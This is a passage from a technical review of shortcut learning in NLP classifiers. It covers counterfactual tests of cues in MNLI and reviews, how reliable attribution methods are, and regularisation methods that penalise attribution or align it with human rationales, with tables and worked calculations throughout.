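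| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the same patterns were confirmed with all three seeds. Both models were trained on the same data and tested with the same edits, so the correlation in the data can't explain why they differ. The difference is clearest in the seventh row, where the odds ratio is 5.39. BERT's probability fell significantly, while RoBERTa's showed no sign of an effect (*t* = −0.11).

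The test in the last row didn't show that the model uses the pattern, but this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The pattern has the highest odds ratio, and the researchers take its rejection as a sign that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee use. But the average change, −7.4 points, is close to that of confirmed patterns, and with only 27 edited pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance at the 1% level would require nearly 120 pairs.

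Errors in the edits can bias the results in either direction. A person who checked 50 of the MNLI edits by a strict standard found that five had changed the correct label, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". A good model should change its answer when the label changes, so if 10% of the edits changed the label, the average probability could fall by up to 10 points without any shortcut, about as much as it fell in the table. Label changes are unlikely to explain BERT's results for the three patterns that didn't affect RoBERTa, since they would have affected RoBERTa too. They may explain part of the effect for the other six patterns.

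An edit can also leave some of the cue behind. One hypothesis stated that no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code counts the negation as gone because "cannot" isn't among its 21 words, but the sentence still contains negation, which would affect a model that responds to negation in general. The edit also removed four patterns at once, so the measured change doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

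A model may use a cue even if its prediction stays the same when the cue is removed. In two sets of film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "excellent" predicted the label well, but rewriting the reviews to remove them changed BERT's probability by less than one point on average. The researchers conclude that BERT isn't exploiting these words as shortcuts, which is reasonable, since the words are part of what the task measures. But the rewritten reviews still had to express the same opinion, so BERT may have relied on the new wording instead.

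### Do attributions find known shortcuts?

Testing an attribution method requires a model whose shortcut is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained such models on two sets of film reviews and one of online comments, after inserting artificial words into the texts. The simplest shortcut was a single word that determined the label. In the others, a word affected the label only if a second word was present, or the order of two words determined the label. The trained models scored almost 100% on a test set where only the inserted words predicted the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

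A good method should rank the inserted words at the top. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked words that were inserted, as a range over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 87–100 | 37–100 |
| Gradient times input | 29–59 | 35–100 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29–59 | 67–100 |
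| Integrated gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 47–99 | 71–100 |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | 59–100 | 66–100 |

The simplest method was the best for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM, so a method that works on one architecture may fail on another. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking the vector's length, reduced precision to below 50% throughout. Each figure comes from a single training run, but many of the gaps are large.

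With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scored exactly the same as gradient times input on BERT, however many steps it used. This is probably because BERT first rescales each word's vector to a standard size. Shrinking the vectors towards zero then changes almost nothing until they are nearly zero, so most of the steps between the input and the baseline add no new information. This would also explain why gradient times input does badly on BERT, since it measures the effect of this kind of shrinking.

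Attribution scores can also follow patterns that have nothing to do with the task. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random sequences with random labels, so no word or position carried any information. Yet the highest scores fell in consistent places. On ModernBERT, for instance, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the text. A tester can run the same check by training on shuffled labels and seeing which words still score highest.

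Agreement between attribution methods is only weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) found that the methods agreed well with one another but poorly with measured causal effects. They were also much better at locating sentiment that had been added to a text than sentiment that had been deleted, where they did little better than chance. Xie studied features inside the model rather than input words, but the second problem seems likely to apply to words too, because there is no word to highlight when a model relies on the absence of negation.

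Word overlap is difficult for a similar reason. A high score on "doctor" doesn't show whether the model responded to the word itself or to its presence in both sentences. Bastings and colleagues limited their tests to shortcuts made of particular words, partly because people would struggle to recognise anything more abstract from highlights.

### Tracing a shortcut through the model

To study how a model processes a shortcut internally, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "bad" actor's name replaced the original, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" actor's name. In a sample of 5,000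 reviews, the size of the MNLI sample GPT-4o searched, each name would appear about 15 times at most, so a statistical search could easily miss it.

To find the components responsible for the shortcut, researchers ran the model on the same review with the shortcut name and with a neutral one. They then copied one component's internal values from the second run into the first and measured how much the output changed. The first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each word separately, mattered most in the early stages. A few attention heads in the last layers, which move information between words, then passed the result to the position where the model makes its prediction.

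Copying only this pathway's values from a run with a "bad" actor's name into a neutral run lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points, over half of the 19.5-point drop from inserting the name itself. Switching off the attention heads cut the average damage done by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on the original reviews. These results are stronger evidence than an attribution score because they come from intervening in the model.

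Eshuijs and colleagues also used this finding to build an attribution method. It selects the heads that push the output towards a label and scores each word by how much it contributes to the output through those heads. The method separated shortcut names from neutral names about as well as LIME, and better than integrated gradients, with one pass through the model instead of 3,000. The experiments cover only GPT-2 and actors' names. If a model collects the meaning of a whole sentence at the final full stop, the method will give the full stop a high score.

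### Ranking models by their attributions

If attributions reveal shortcuts, they should help predict which models will fail on a challenge set. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, using ten labelled examples at a time. They fine-tuned several versions of RoBERTa with different amounts of HANS or PAWS data, so that some did better on these sets than others, then tried to pick the better model in each pair. For PAWS, one score was the average attribution on the swapped words, such as "good" and "bad". The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each approach picked the better model. Guessing gives about 50%.

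| Ranking by | PAWS | HANS, subsequence | HANS, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Best attribution score | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Worst attribution score | 56.6 | 50.4 | 50.6 |

The best attribution scores beat plain accuracy by 0.7 to 5.5 points, but all three target the known heuristic. Someone who doesn't know the heuristic could easily choose a nearly useless score, while measuring accuracy on ten examples doesn't require that choice.

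The comparison is harder to interpret when the models have different architectures. In that case, accuracy on the ten examples identified the right model 61% of the time, and the two best attribution scores did so 83% of the time. But there were only three pairs of models per dataset, and on PAWS one of those two scores was right almost every time for some pairs and never for others. That score evidently reflected stable differences between architectures that have little to do with shortcuts.

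### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All these experiments check whether attributions highlight a cue that the researchers already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the tester doesn't know the cue. They trained some image classifiers that relied on an artificial cue, such as a small text tag, and others that didn't. Four gradient-based methods highlighted the tag in both kinds of model. On a dog-breed task, the similarity between the attributions and a map showing only the tag (1 means identical) was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't.

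They also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. With no explanations, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious cue was 4. With attribution maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about such cues. The median fell to 2, a rejection, only among people who had been warned and who used a different method, which tests for concepts named in advance.

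These results are for images, and an odd word in a text may be easier to notice than a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods can detect unknown cues. False alarms are still a concern for text, because Bastings and colleagues measured precision only on models that used the inserted words. A tester could check for them by inserting the same words into texts for a model trained on the original data and confirming that the explanation method doesn't rank those words at the top.

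Attributions are safer for choosing which cues to test than for concluding that a model uses them. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses them to choose which words to change, then checks how the predictions respond, and reports that models relied too heavily on names and topical keywords. With this approach, wrongly flagging a word leads only to a few unnecessary edits. Cues that the attributions miss will still go untested, so it makes sense to also edit the strongest patterns from the data search, whatever their attribution scores.

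## Penalising attribution on suspected shortcut words

If edits confirm that a model relies on certain words, a developer can train it again with a penalty for relying on them. Attribution-guided regularisation adds this penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × *R*(*A*).

The task loss is the usual cross-entropy, *A* is the list of attribution scores, and *R* combines the scores of the suspected words into one number, for instance by summing their squares. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and λ = 0 gives standard fine-tuning.

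### Penalising the gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the gradient itself. Their method needs a mask, which assigns each input feature a 1 if someone has marked it as irrelevant to the label and a 0 otherwise. For one training example, the penalty is

λ × Σᵢ (*mᵢ* × ∂/∂*xᵢ* Σₖ ln *pₖ*)²,

where *mᵢ* is the mask for feature *i* and *pₖ* is the model's probability for label *k*. They also used weight decay, a small penalty on the square of every weight.

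Penalising gradients on suspected shortcut words is better than rewarding large gradients on relevant features, because the latter should be small when an input is far from the boundary between two labels, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be elsewhere.

Training with this penalty requires differentiating twice. The first differentiation is of the output with respect to the input, which gives the attributions. The second is of the penalty with respect to the weights, which takes extra time and memory and works only if the software keeps track of the first. If the software treats the attributions as fixed numbers, the penalty appears in the reported loss but has no effect on the weights.

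λ sets the trade-off between fitting the training labels and avoiding reliance on the marked features. Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ because the validation examples contain the same cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the task loss and the attribution penalty are about the same size. In their tests, changing λ from that value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ made the task loss negligible relative to the penalty, and the model did no better than guessing.

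Their clearest result is on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner of each image. The shade of the patch indicates the digit in training but is random in the test set. A small network scored 55% on this test set, compared with 96% on digits without patches. Penalising attribution on the patch closed the gap. Their only text data were newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, and they did not test the penalty there against a known shortcut.

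### A calculation with three words

Suppose a classifier reads the film review "brilliant Spielberg film", whose correct label is "positive". The model adds up one weight per word and turns the sum *z* into a probability, *p* = σ(*z*). "Spielberg" is the suspected shortcut. A simple penalty is λ times the squared gradient of ln *p* for that word, which works out as

λ × (*w* × (1 − *p*))²,

where *w* is the word's weight.

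Let the weights be 1 for "brilliant", 2 for "Spielberg" and 0 for "film", and let λ = 5. Then *z* = 3, *p* = 0.953 and the task loss is −ln 0.953 = 0.0486. The attribution on "Spielberg" is 2 × 0.0474 = 0.0949. The penalty is therefore 5 × 0.0949² = 0.0450, which brings the total loss to 0.0936. The table compares this model with two others.

| Weights for "brilliant", "Spielberg", "film" | *p* | Task loss | Attribution on "Spielberg" | Penalty | Total loss |
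|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.953 | 0.0486 | 0.0949 | 0.0450 | 0.0936 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.953 | 0.0486 | 0 | 0 | 0.0486 |
| 2, 4, 0 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | 0.0030 |

The second model ignores "Spielberg", and its total loss is about half that of the first, as intended. But the third model has by far the lowest loss, even though "Spielberg" counts twice as much in it as in the first. This is because its output is saturated, which makes the gradient tiny.

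The derivative of the attribution *w*(1 − *p*) with respect to *w* is (1 − *p*)(1 − *wp*), which for the first model is 0.047 × (1 − 1.905) ≈ −0.043. Raising the weight on "Spielberg" therefore lowers the attribution, so gradient descent on the penalty increases the weight.

The formula of Ross and colleagues avoids this problem by adding up the log probabilities of all the labels. With two labels, the gradient becomes *w*(1 − 2*p*), and its square rises from 3.3 for the first model to 15.8 for the third. However, the gradient is zero whenever *p* = 0.5, so the formula gives no penalty there, however large *w* is. Weight decay also penalises the third model, but only slightly if the decay is weak.

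A deep network can lower its attribution on a word in many ways without ceasing to use it. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) deliberately built an extreme case by merging a trained model with a second one whose gradients drown out the first model's but which leaves the predictions unaffected. The merged model's gradients could then highlight words like "the", including on NLI. Ordinary training may never find such a solution, but low attribution after training with a penalty is still weak evidence that the model has stopped using the word. Changing the word and checking whether the prediction changes gives better evidence.

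### Making the training labels less certain

Two earlier methods estimate how strongly each training example encourages the model to use a shortcut, then train the model to be less confident on the examples with the highest estimates. Neither method constrains the gradients.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ranked the words in the training data by how informative they are about each label. For a word *w* and label *y*, the score is *p*(*w*, *y*) × log(*p*(*y*|*w*)/*p*(*y*)), which is high for words that are both frequent and predictive. An example is suspect if one of the two words with the highest integrated gradients is in the top 5% of this ranking. It is also suspect if its attributions barely change between the first epoch and the last, since models tend to learn shortcuts early. The two measures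 are combined into a shortcut degree *b* between 0 and 1.

A second model then learns partly from the first model's probabilities, after a formula has flattened them:

*sⱼ* = *pⱼ*^(1−*b*) / Σₖ *pₖ*^(1−*b*).

If the first model gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to the three labels and *b* is 0.5, the new targets are 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. With *b* = 0 the targets are the first model's probabilities, and with *b* = 1 all three are equal. These targets make up 80% of the loss and the true label the other 20%.

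Du and colleagues used BERT with an extra recurrent layer and averaged over three seeds. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 58.0%, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84%. As a placebo, they assigned the shortcut degrees to examples at random. HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%, so more than half of the gain came from making labels less certain in general. On the "hard" part of MNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails, the placebo lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 73.7%, while the real method raised it to 77.1%. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more for cues within the hypothesis, which the method targets.

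Du and colleagues planted a shortcut by putting an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment pairs, then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When every test hypothesis had the mark, the model answered "entailment" every time. When trained with their method, it got 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs right, so the mark still determined most of its answers.

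*HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) tries to separate shortcut words from words that predict the label for good reasons. It uses EZ-Reader, a simulation of human reading, to estimate how long a person would look at each word. A word is suspect if the model's attention ties it to a label much more strongly than the simulated gaze does. (Attention weights control how the model mixes information between words, and are not the same as attributions.) *HuaSLIM* gives flatter training targets to examples with more suspect words. A second loss term penalises the squared difference between the model's attention and the simulated gaze.

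HuaSLIM raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 70.1%. Accuracy was 64.2% without the adjustment to the targets and 68.9% without the gaze term. Most of the gain again depends on making the targets less certain, and little of it on making the model attend to the same words as a reader.

### Masking the words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, penalise the effect of removing suspected words instead of the gradient. The name stands for Divergence-Based Regularization, and the method has four steps:

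1. Fine-tune BERT as usual and find the three words in each example with the highest integrated gradients.
2. Train a very small network to predict the label from those three words alone. If it is confident, the example probably contains a shortcut.
3. Train a new BERT and mask the three words with a probability that depends on this confidence.
4. Add λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the new model's outputs for the original text and for the masked text. The divergence is zero if the two outputs are the same.

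This needs only first derivatives during the final training, and it is harder to evade than the gradient penalty. In the three-word example, removing "Spielberg" lowers the first model's output from 0.953 to 0.731, a divergence of 0.050. With the weights doubled, the output falls from 0.998 to 0.881, a divergence of 0.038. Doubling the weights cuts this penalty by about a quarter, whereas it cut the gradient penalty by 99%.

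The method is weakest in how it chooses words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the top three may include words that carry the meaning, such as "excellent" in a film review, and a model that ignored those would be worse at the task, so they mask at random instead of every time. Always masking the three words gave 67.4% on HANS, compared with 68.6% for random masking. On MNLI, the words most associated with contradiction were "not", "no" and "never", which are plausible shortcuts. The list for entailment began with "the" and "and". Leaving such common words unmasked raised the HANS score slightly, to 68.9%.

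### Their results on HANS and PAWS

The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent for these three methods.

| Method | MNLI, standard | MNLI, with the method | HANS, standard | HANS, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 84.2 | 84.4 | 52.2 | 58.0 |
| HuaSLIM | 84.2 | 84.7 | 61.5 | 70.1 |
| DBR | 84.5 | 84.5 | 62.4 | 68.6 |

The HANS scores for standard fine-tuning differ by ten points, which is more than any of the methods gained. Du and colleagues suspect that their extra layer worsened the shortcut learning. Training length may also matter, since DBR's final model trained for 12 epochs and HANS accuracy can keep rising until around the tenth, even without a remedy.

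None of the three HANS results includes the spread between seeds, so it has to be estimated from another paper. In *UNMASK*, BERT's overall HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with standard fine-tuning and 2.1 to 4.4 points with six debiasing methods. If the spread is similar here, the difference between two debiased versions with three seeds each would have a standard error of about 2 to 4 points, so the 2.8-point gap between Du and colleagues' method and its placebo could easily be chance.

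All three papers also give only the total HANS score, so part of each gain could come from a general shift towards "non-entailment". Each method targets individual words, while HANS tests for reliance on word overlap. Du and colleagues only observe that a model which relies less on single words also does better on HANS. A plausible but untested explanation for DBR's gain is that masking a word in only one of the sentences lowers the overlap, and the model learns to give the same answer anyway.

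Two of the three methods were also tested on PAWS after training on QQP. HuaSLIM raised BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 91.0% on paraphrases and from 23.2% to 52.7% on non-paraphrases. Since both figures rose, a shift towards one label can't explain the improvement. But only about 31% of the test pairs are paraphrases, so overall accuracy is around 65%, slightly below the 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

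DBR raised total PAWS accuracy from 33.5% to 41.8%, with QQP accuracy almost unchanged at 90.7%. The gain is modest, and without separate figures for the two labels, it might only mean that the model answers "paraphrase" less often. The 33.5% baseline is identical to the figure Zhang and colleagues published with PAWS in 2019, so it may come from different training code than the DBR result. Li and colleagues write that DBR beat every other debiasing method on HANS, but their table shows one at 68.7% and another tied with DBR at 68.6%.

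### Stabilising the gradient

A gradient can be small for one input and large for a very similar one. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood of each example:

λ × max ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε.

The mask *m* restricts both the changes and the penalty to the suspected features, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so the method approximates it.

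For text, the method swaps suspected words for other suspected words. One version tries random swaps and keeps the largest gradients. Another replaces the suspected words one at a time, choosing whichever replacement gives the largest gradient of the loss.

The three-word example shows why this could help. Suppose the model with doubled weights also gives "Jonah" a weight of −4, because that name is associated with negative reviews. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Jonah" changes *z* from 6 to −2, so *p* falls to 0.119 and the size of the gradient for the name rises from 0.01 to 4 × 0.881 ≈ 3.5. The penalty would therefore be too small to discourage the shortcut on the original review, but very large after the swap.

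Their only language test is close to this example. In Decoy IMDB, every positive training review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In each test review, one of the two names, chosen at random, appears in a random position. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations across runs. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups in the test set.

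| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty at the original text | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Average gradient over random swaps of any words | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| Largest gradient over random swaps of suspected words | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Largest gradient by search | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

The penalty works here, and stabilising it helps. But the method received the list of suspected words in advance, and the planted names predicted the label perfectly. A developer with that list could just delete the two names from every review, an alternative the comparison doesn't include. Ghitu and colleagues did not test the method on HANS or PAWS, where deleting words would not help because the shortcut lies in the relation between two sentences.

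The other five datasets contain images. The best method on them calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient. On Decoy MNIST, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.7%, compared with 85.4% for the ordinary gradient penalty. It was not applied to text, so these results can't be extended to language models.

Two of the image experiments by Ghitu and colleagues are also relevant to using such a penalty on text. In the first, they reduced the share of training images with masks but left weight decay unchanged, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. They suspect that weight decay explains much of the success of earlier attribution penalties, or is at least necessary for it. An experiment on an attribution penalty should therefore include a baseline with the same weight decay. In the second, they damaged the masks in different ways. Masks that were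 too large did the most harm because they also covered relevant features, while masks that were too small had little effect.

### Penalising whatever scores highest

*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni, 2026) presents a method, AGM, that needs no list of suspected words. During training, AGM computes attributions by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the hidden states in RoBERTa's last layer. It flags the top quarter of words in each text by attribution and adds 0.1 times the mean of their squared attributions to the loss.

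The full version adds a second penalty. It replaces the flagged words with others that a language model suggests and keeps the new text if the predicted label stays the same. It then penalises differences between the internal representations of the original and new texts. Training takes two to three times as long as standard fine-tuning.

Harkare and colleagues tested whether a sentiment classifier still works on a new kind of text. They took 10,000 training texts from each of four sources: IMDb film reviews, Amazon product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets from Sentiment140. They trained on three sources and tested on the fourth, using eight seeds. Their main measure is the gap in F1 score between the training sources and the new one.

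Tweets were by far the hardest case. The table compares AGM with four methods for training on several sources. IRM looks for a classifier that is optimal for every source, Fish aligns the gradients from different sources, DRO minimises the loss on the worst source, and DANN trains the model to remove information about which source a text came from.

| Method | Gap on Sentiment140 | F1 on Sentiment140 |
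|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.238 | 0.706 ± 0.034 |
| AGM | 0.244 | 0.706 ± 0.015 |
| Fish | 0.247 | 0.707 ± 0.021 |
| DRO | 0.248 | 0.703 ± 0.029 |
| DANN | 0.264 | 0.688 ± 0.036 |

The first four are practically tied. AGM varied less between seeds than IRM, which is an advantage for someone who can do only one run.

The paper omits a more important baseline, standard fine-tuning on the same three sources. It gives a gap of 0.271 for ordinary RoBERTa, but this is an average over models trained on one source each. One of those models, trained only on Amazon reviews, scored 0.710 on the tweets, and a BERT trained the same way scored 0.720. These scores make it doubtful that AGM improves on ordinary training, although nobody could have known beforehand that Amazon would be the best source.

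The gap is also an awkward measure because it can shrink when a method does worse on its training sources. With Amazon as the new source, AGM scored 0.935 on Amazon and 0.914 on its training sources, so the reported gap of 0.021 reflects better performance on the new source. A slightly lower Amazon score would have made the gap smaller.

The decisive comparison is with a placebo that penalises randomly chosen words. The gap on Sentiment140 was 0.244 ± 0.015 for AGM and 0.261 ± 0.020 for the placebo. With eight seeds each, an unpaired *t*-test gives

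*t* = (0.261 − 0.244) / √((0.015² + 0.020²)/8) = 0.017 / 0.0088 ≈ 1.9.

The usual 5% threshold is about 2.15, so the result falls a little short. The version without the second penalty has the same mean gap but a larger spread, which gives a *t* of about 1.6. On the other three sources, AGM and the placebo were within 0.003 of each other. If the true difference on tweets is 0.017, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 17 seeds per method. Both methods used the same eight seeds, so a paired test might be more sensitive, but it would need the individual results.

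There is some evidence that attributions select better words than chance, but Harkare and colleagues overstate it when they write that the comparison confirms this. Even a significant result wouldn't show that the selected words were spurious, because a high attribution only means that the model relies on a word, and a good sentiment classifier should rely on words like "terrible". AGM flags a quarter of the words in every text, including texts without any shortcut, so it probably penalises many real sentiment words. In the paper's examples, AGM spread the attributions more evenly, and usernames and slang no longer had the highest scores. The model may have stopped using those words, or the penalty may only have flattened the scores.

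AGM measures attribution at the last layer, which adds to this doubt. By that layer, RoBERTa has mixed information from all the words, so a username may still have affected other positions even if the score at its own position is low. The gradient of the loss also contains the factor 1 − *p* from the three-word example, so the penalty nearly vanishes once the model is confident about a training text.

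Harkare and colleagues first hoped to use attributions to predict which transfers would fail. They averaged the integrated gradients for each source and measured how much the averages differed between two sources. Across 12 pairs of sources, three versions of this "attribution drift" had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the gap. One version compared only words that occur in both sources, which excludes the usernames and slang suspected of causing the failures. These results don't support using attribution drift as a warning sign, though 12 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

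AGM's tests cover only English sentiment and do not include HANS or PAWS. None of the five language studies tested PAWS-X, so there is no evidence on whether an attribution penalty learned in one language helps in another.

### Cues that are not words

A penalty on words can't easily target a cue such as length, because no single word indicates it. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, faced this problem with a ModernBERT model that grades transcripts of English learners' speech. A learner could get a better grade from the model simply by talking for longer. Its grades had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.66 for human examiners' grades.

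They penalised the correlation itself, using the loss −ρ(grades, human grades) + λρ(grades, word count), where ρ is a smooth approximation of the rank correlation within a batch. The same penalty can be applied to any cue a program can compute. At λ ≈ 0.13, the model's grades correlated with word count as strongly as the examiners' grades did, and its agreement with the examiners remained competitive. Larger values of λ further reduced both the correlation with word count and the agreement with the examiners.

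A program can also compute word overlap for each NLI pair, so the same penalty could apply to it, although Gao and colleagues did not try this. Choosing λ would be harder, because examiners provide a sensible target for the influence of length, but the MNLI labels are themselves strongly tied to overlap. A model that matched the labels' correlation with overlap could still answer "entailment" for every pair with full overlap, and so fail on HANS as badly as before.

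## Training a model to rely on the words people mark as evidence

A developer can penalise a shortcut only after finding it, but people can mark the evidence for a label without knowing of any shortcut. In the review "brilliant Spielberg film", they would mark "brilliant". The marked words are the example's rationale, and training can add a term to the task loss that penalises the model when its attributions disagree with the rationale. Models trained this way often do somewhat better on text from new sources, but there is much less evidence that they do so because they rely on the marked words.

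### Collecting rationales

Most rationales for NLI come from e-SNLI, for which crowd workers highlighted words or wrote an explanation to show why each SNLI pair has its label. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) turned both kinds of answer into a 0 or 1 for each word in the pair. Highlighted words get a 1. With written explanations, a word gets a 1 if it also occurs in the explanation, unless it is a very common word such as "the".

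They then trained the model's attention weights to match this list. At test time, the model receives only the two sentences. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *BERT, are you paying attention?* that the method made NLI models more robust, worked best when it supervised only the top three attention heads, and helped BERT more than the newer DeBERTa.

Researchers can also derive rationales from annotations made for another purpose. In SST, a set of short film reviews, every phrase has a sentiment label, and a simple procedure uses these labels to choose which words to mark as evidence.

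Using a word list takes even less annotation work. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) merged two sentiment dictionaries into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases and marked every match in the reviews. About 93% of the SST training reviews contain at least one match.

### Scoring agreement

Suppose a model's attributions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 0.6 for "brilliant", 0.5 for "Spielberg" and 0.1 for "film". The rationale marks only "brilliant", so its values are 1, 0 and 0. The mean absolute error is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.33, and the mean squared error is (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01)/3 = 0.14. Training to reduce either error pushes the model's scores towards the rationale, which gives all marked words equal importance.

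Order loss requires only that each marked word score higher than every unmarked one. For a marked word with score *a*, where *u* is the highest score of any unmarked word, it adds

(min(*a*/*u* − 1, 0))².

Here *a*/*u* = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the loss is zero, although "Spielberg" matters almost as much as "brilliant". If "Spielberg" scored 0.8, the loss would be (0.75 − 1)² ≈ 0.06.

Joshi and colleagues also tested a form of cross-entropy that averages −ln *a* over the marked words and ignores the others. With gradient scores, a model could lower this loss by scoring every word highly. It can't do this with attention weights, because they sum to 1. For the same reason, when the loss compares a rationale with attention, each word in a two-word rationale gets a target of 0.5.

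### Results on unseen datasets

Joshi and colleagues combined six measures of agreement with three sources of attributions: gradient times input, attention in the last layer, and a separately learned extractor called UNIREX. They fine-tuned BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts, with three seeds per version and λ = 1. The table shows some of the results, as accuracy in per cent for sentiment and F1 for NLI. The models trained on SST and e-SNLI, so the columns for other datasets are OOD.

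| Training | SST | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Gradient times input, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Gradient times input, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
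| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 92.1 ± 1.6 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 73.3 ± 1.2 | 44.2 ± 0.9 |

For sentiment, the gains appeared only out of distribution. On SST, all 18 versions scored within a point of standard fine-tuning, while the better ones gained two or three points on Yelp and about six on Movies, a set of long film reviews.

The NLI results fit this pattern less well. Joshi and colleagues write that no version significantly improved in-distribution performance, but order loss raised F1 on e-SNLI by 2.9 points. The published means and deviations give *t* ≈ 3.3, enough to pass the paper's one-sided test. The baseline is also weak. Its F1 of 76 is not far above the 72% accuracy that a BERT classifier reached on SNLI from the hypotheses alone, so a better-trained model might gain less.

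They also used contrast sets, in which small edits to a test example change its meaning and often its label. Consistency is the percentage of test examples for which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. On IMDb film reviews, consistency rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with gradient times input and to 81.3% with attention, both scored by absolute error.

On an NLI contrast set, however, consistency hardly changed. It was 16.8% with standard fine-tuning and between 14.9% and 19.3% in the gradient and attention versions. Accuracy on the edited pairs rose from 43.7% to around 52% in most gradient versions, so the models classified more individual pairs correctly but not more whole groups. This is weak evidence that they had learned the distinctions the edits test.

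The third kind of test used template sentences to check vocabulary, logic, names and robustness to typos. Gradient times input lowered the average failure rate with all six measures. Attention gave mixed results, and UNIREX did worse than standard fine-tuning.

Training with the word list worked about as well as training with rationales for individual reviews. With gradient times input and absolute error, the list gave 95.8% on Movies and 83.5% consistency on IMDb. But on the template tests, only one version trained with the list beat standard fine-tuning.

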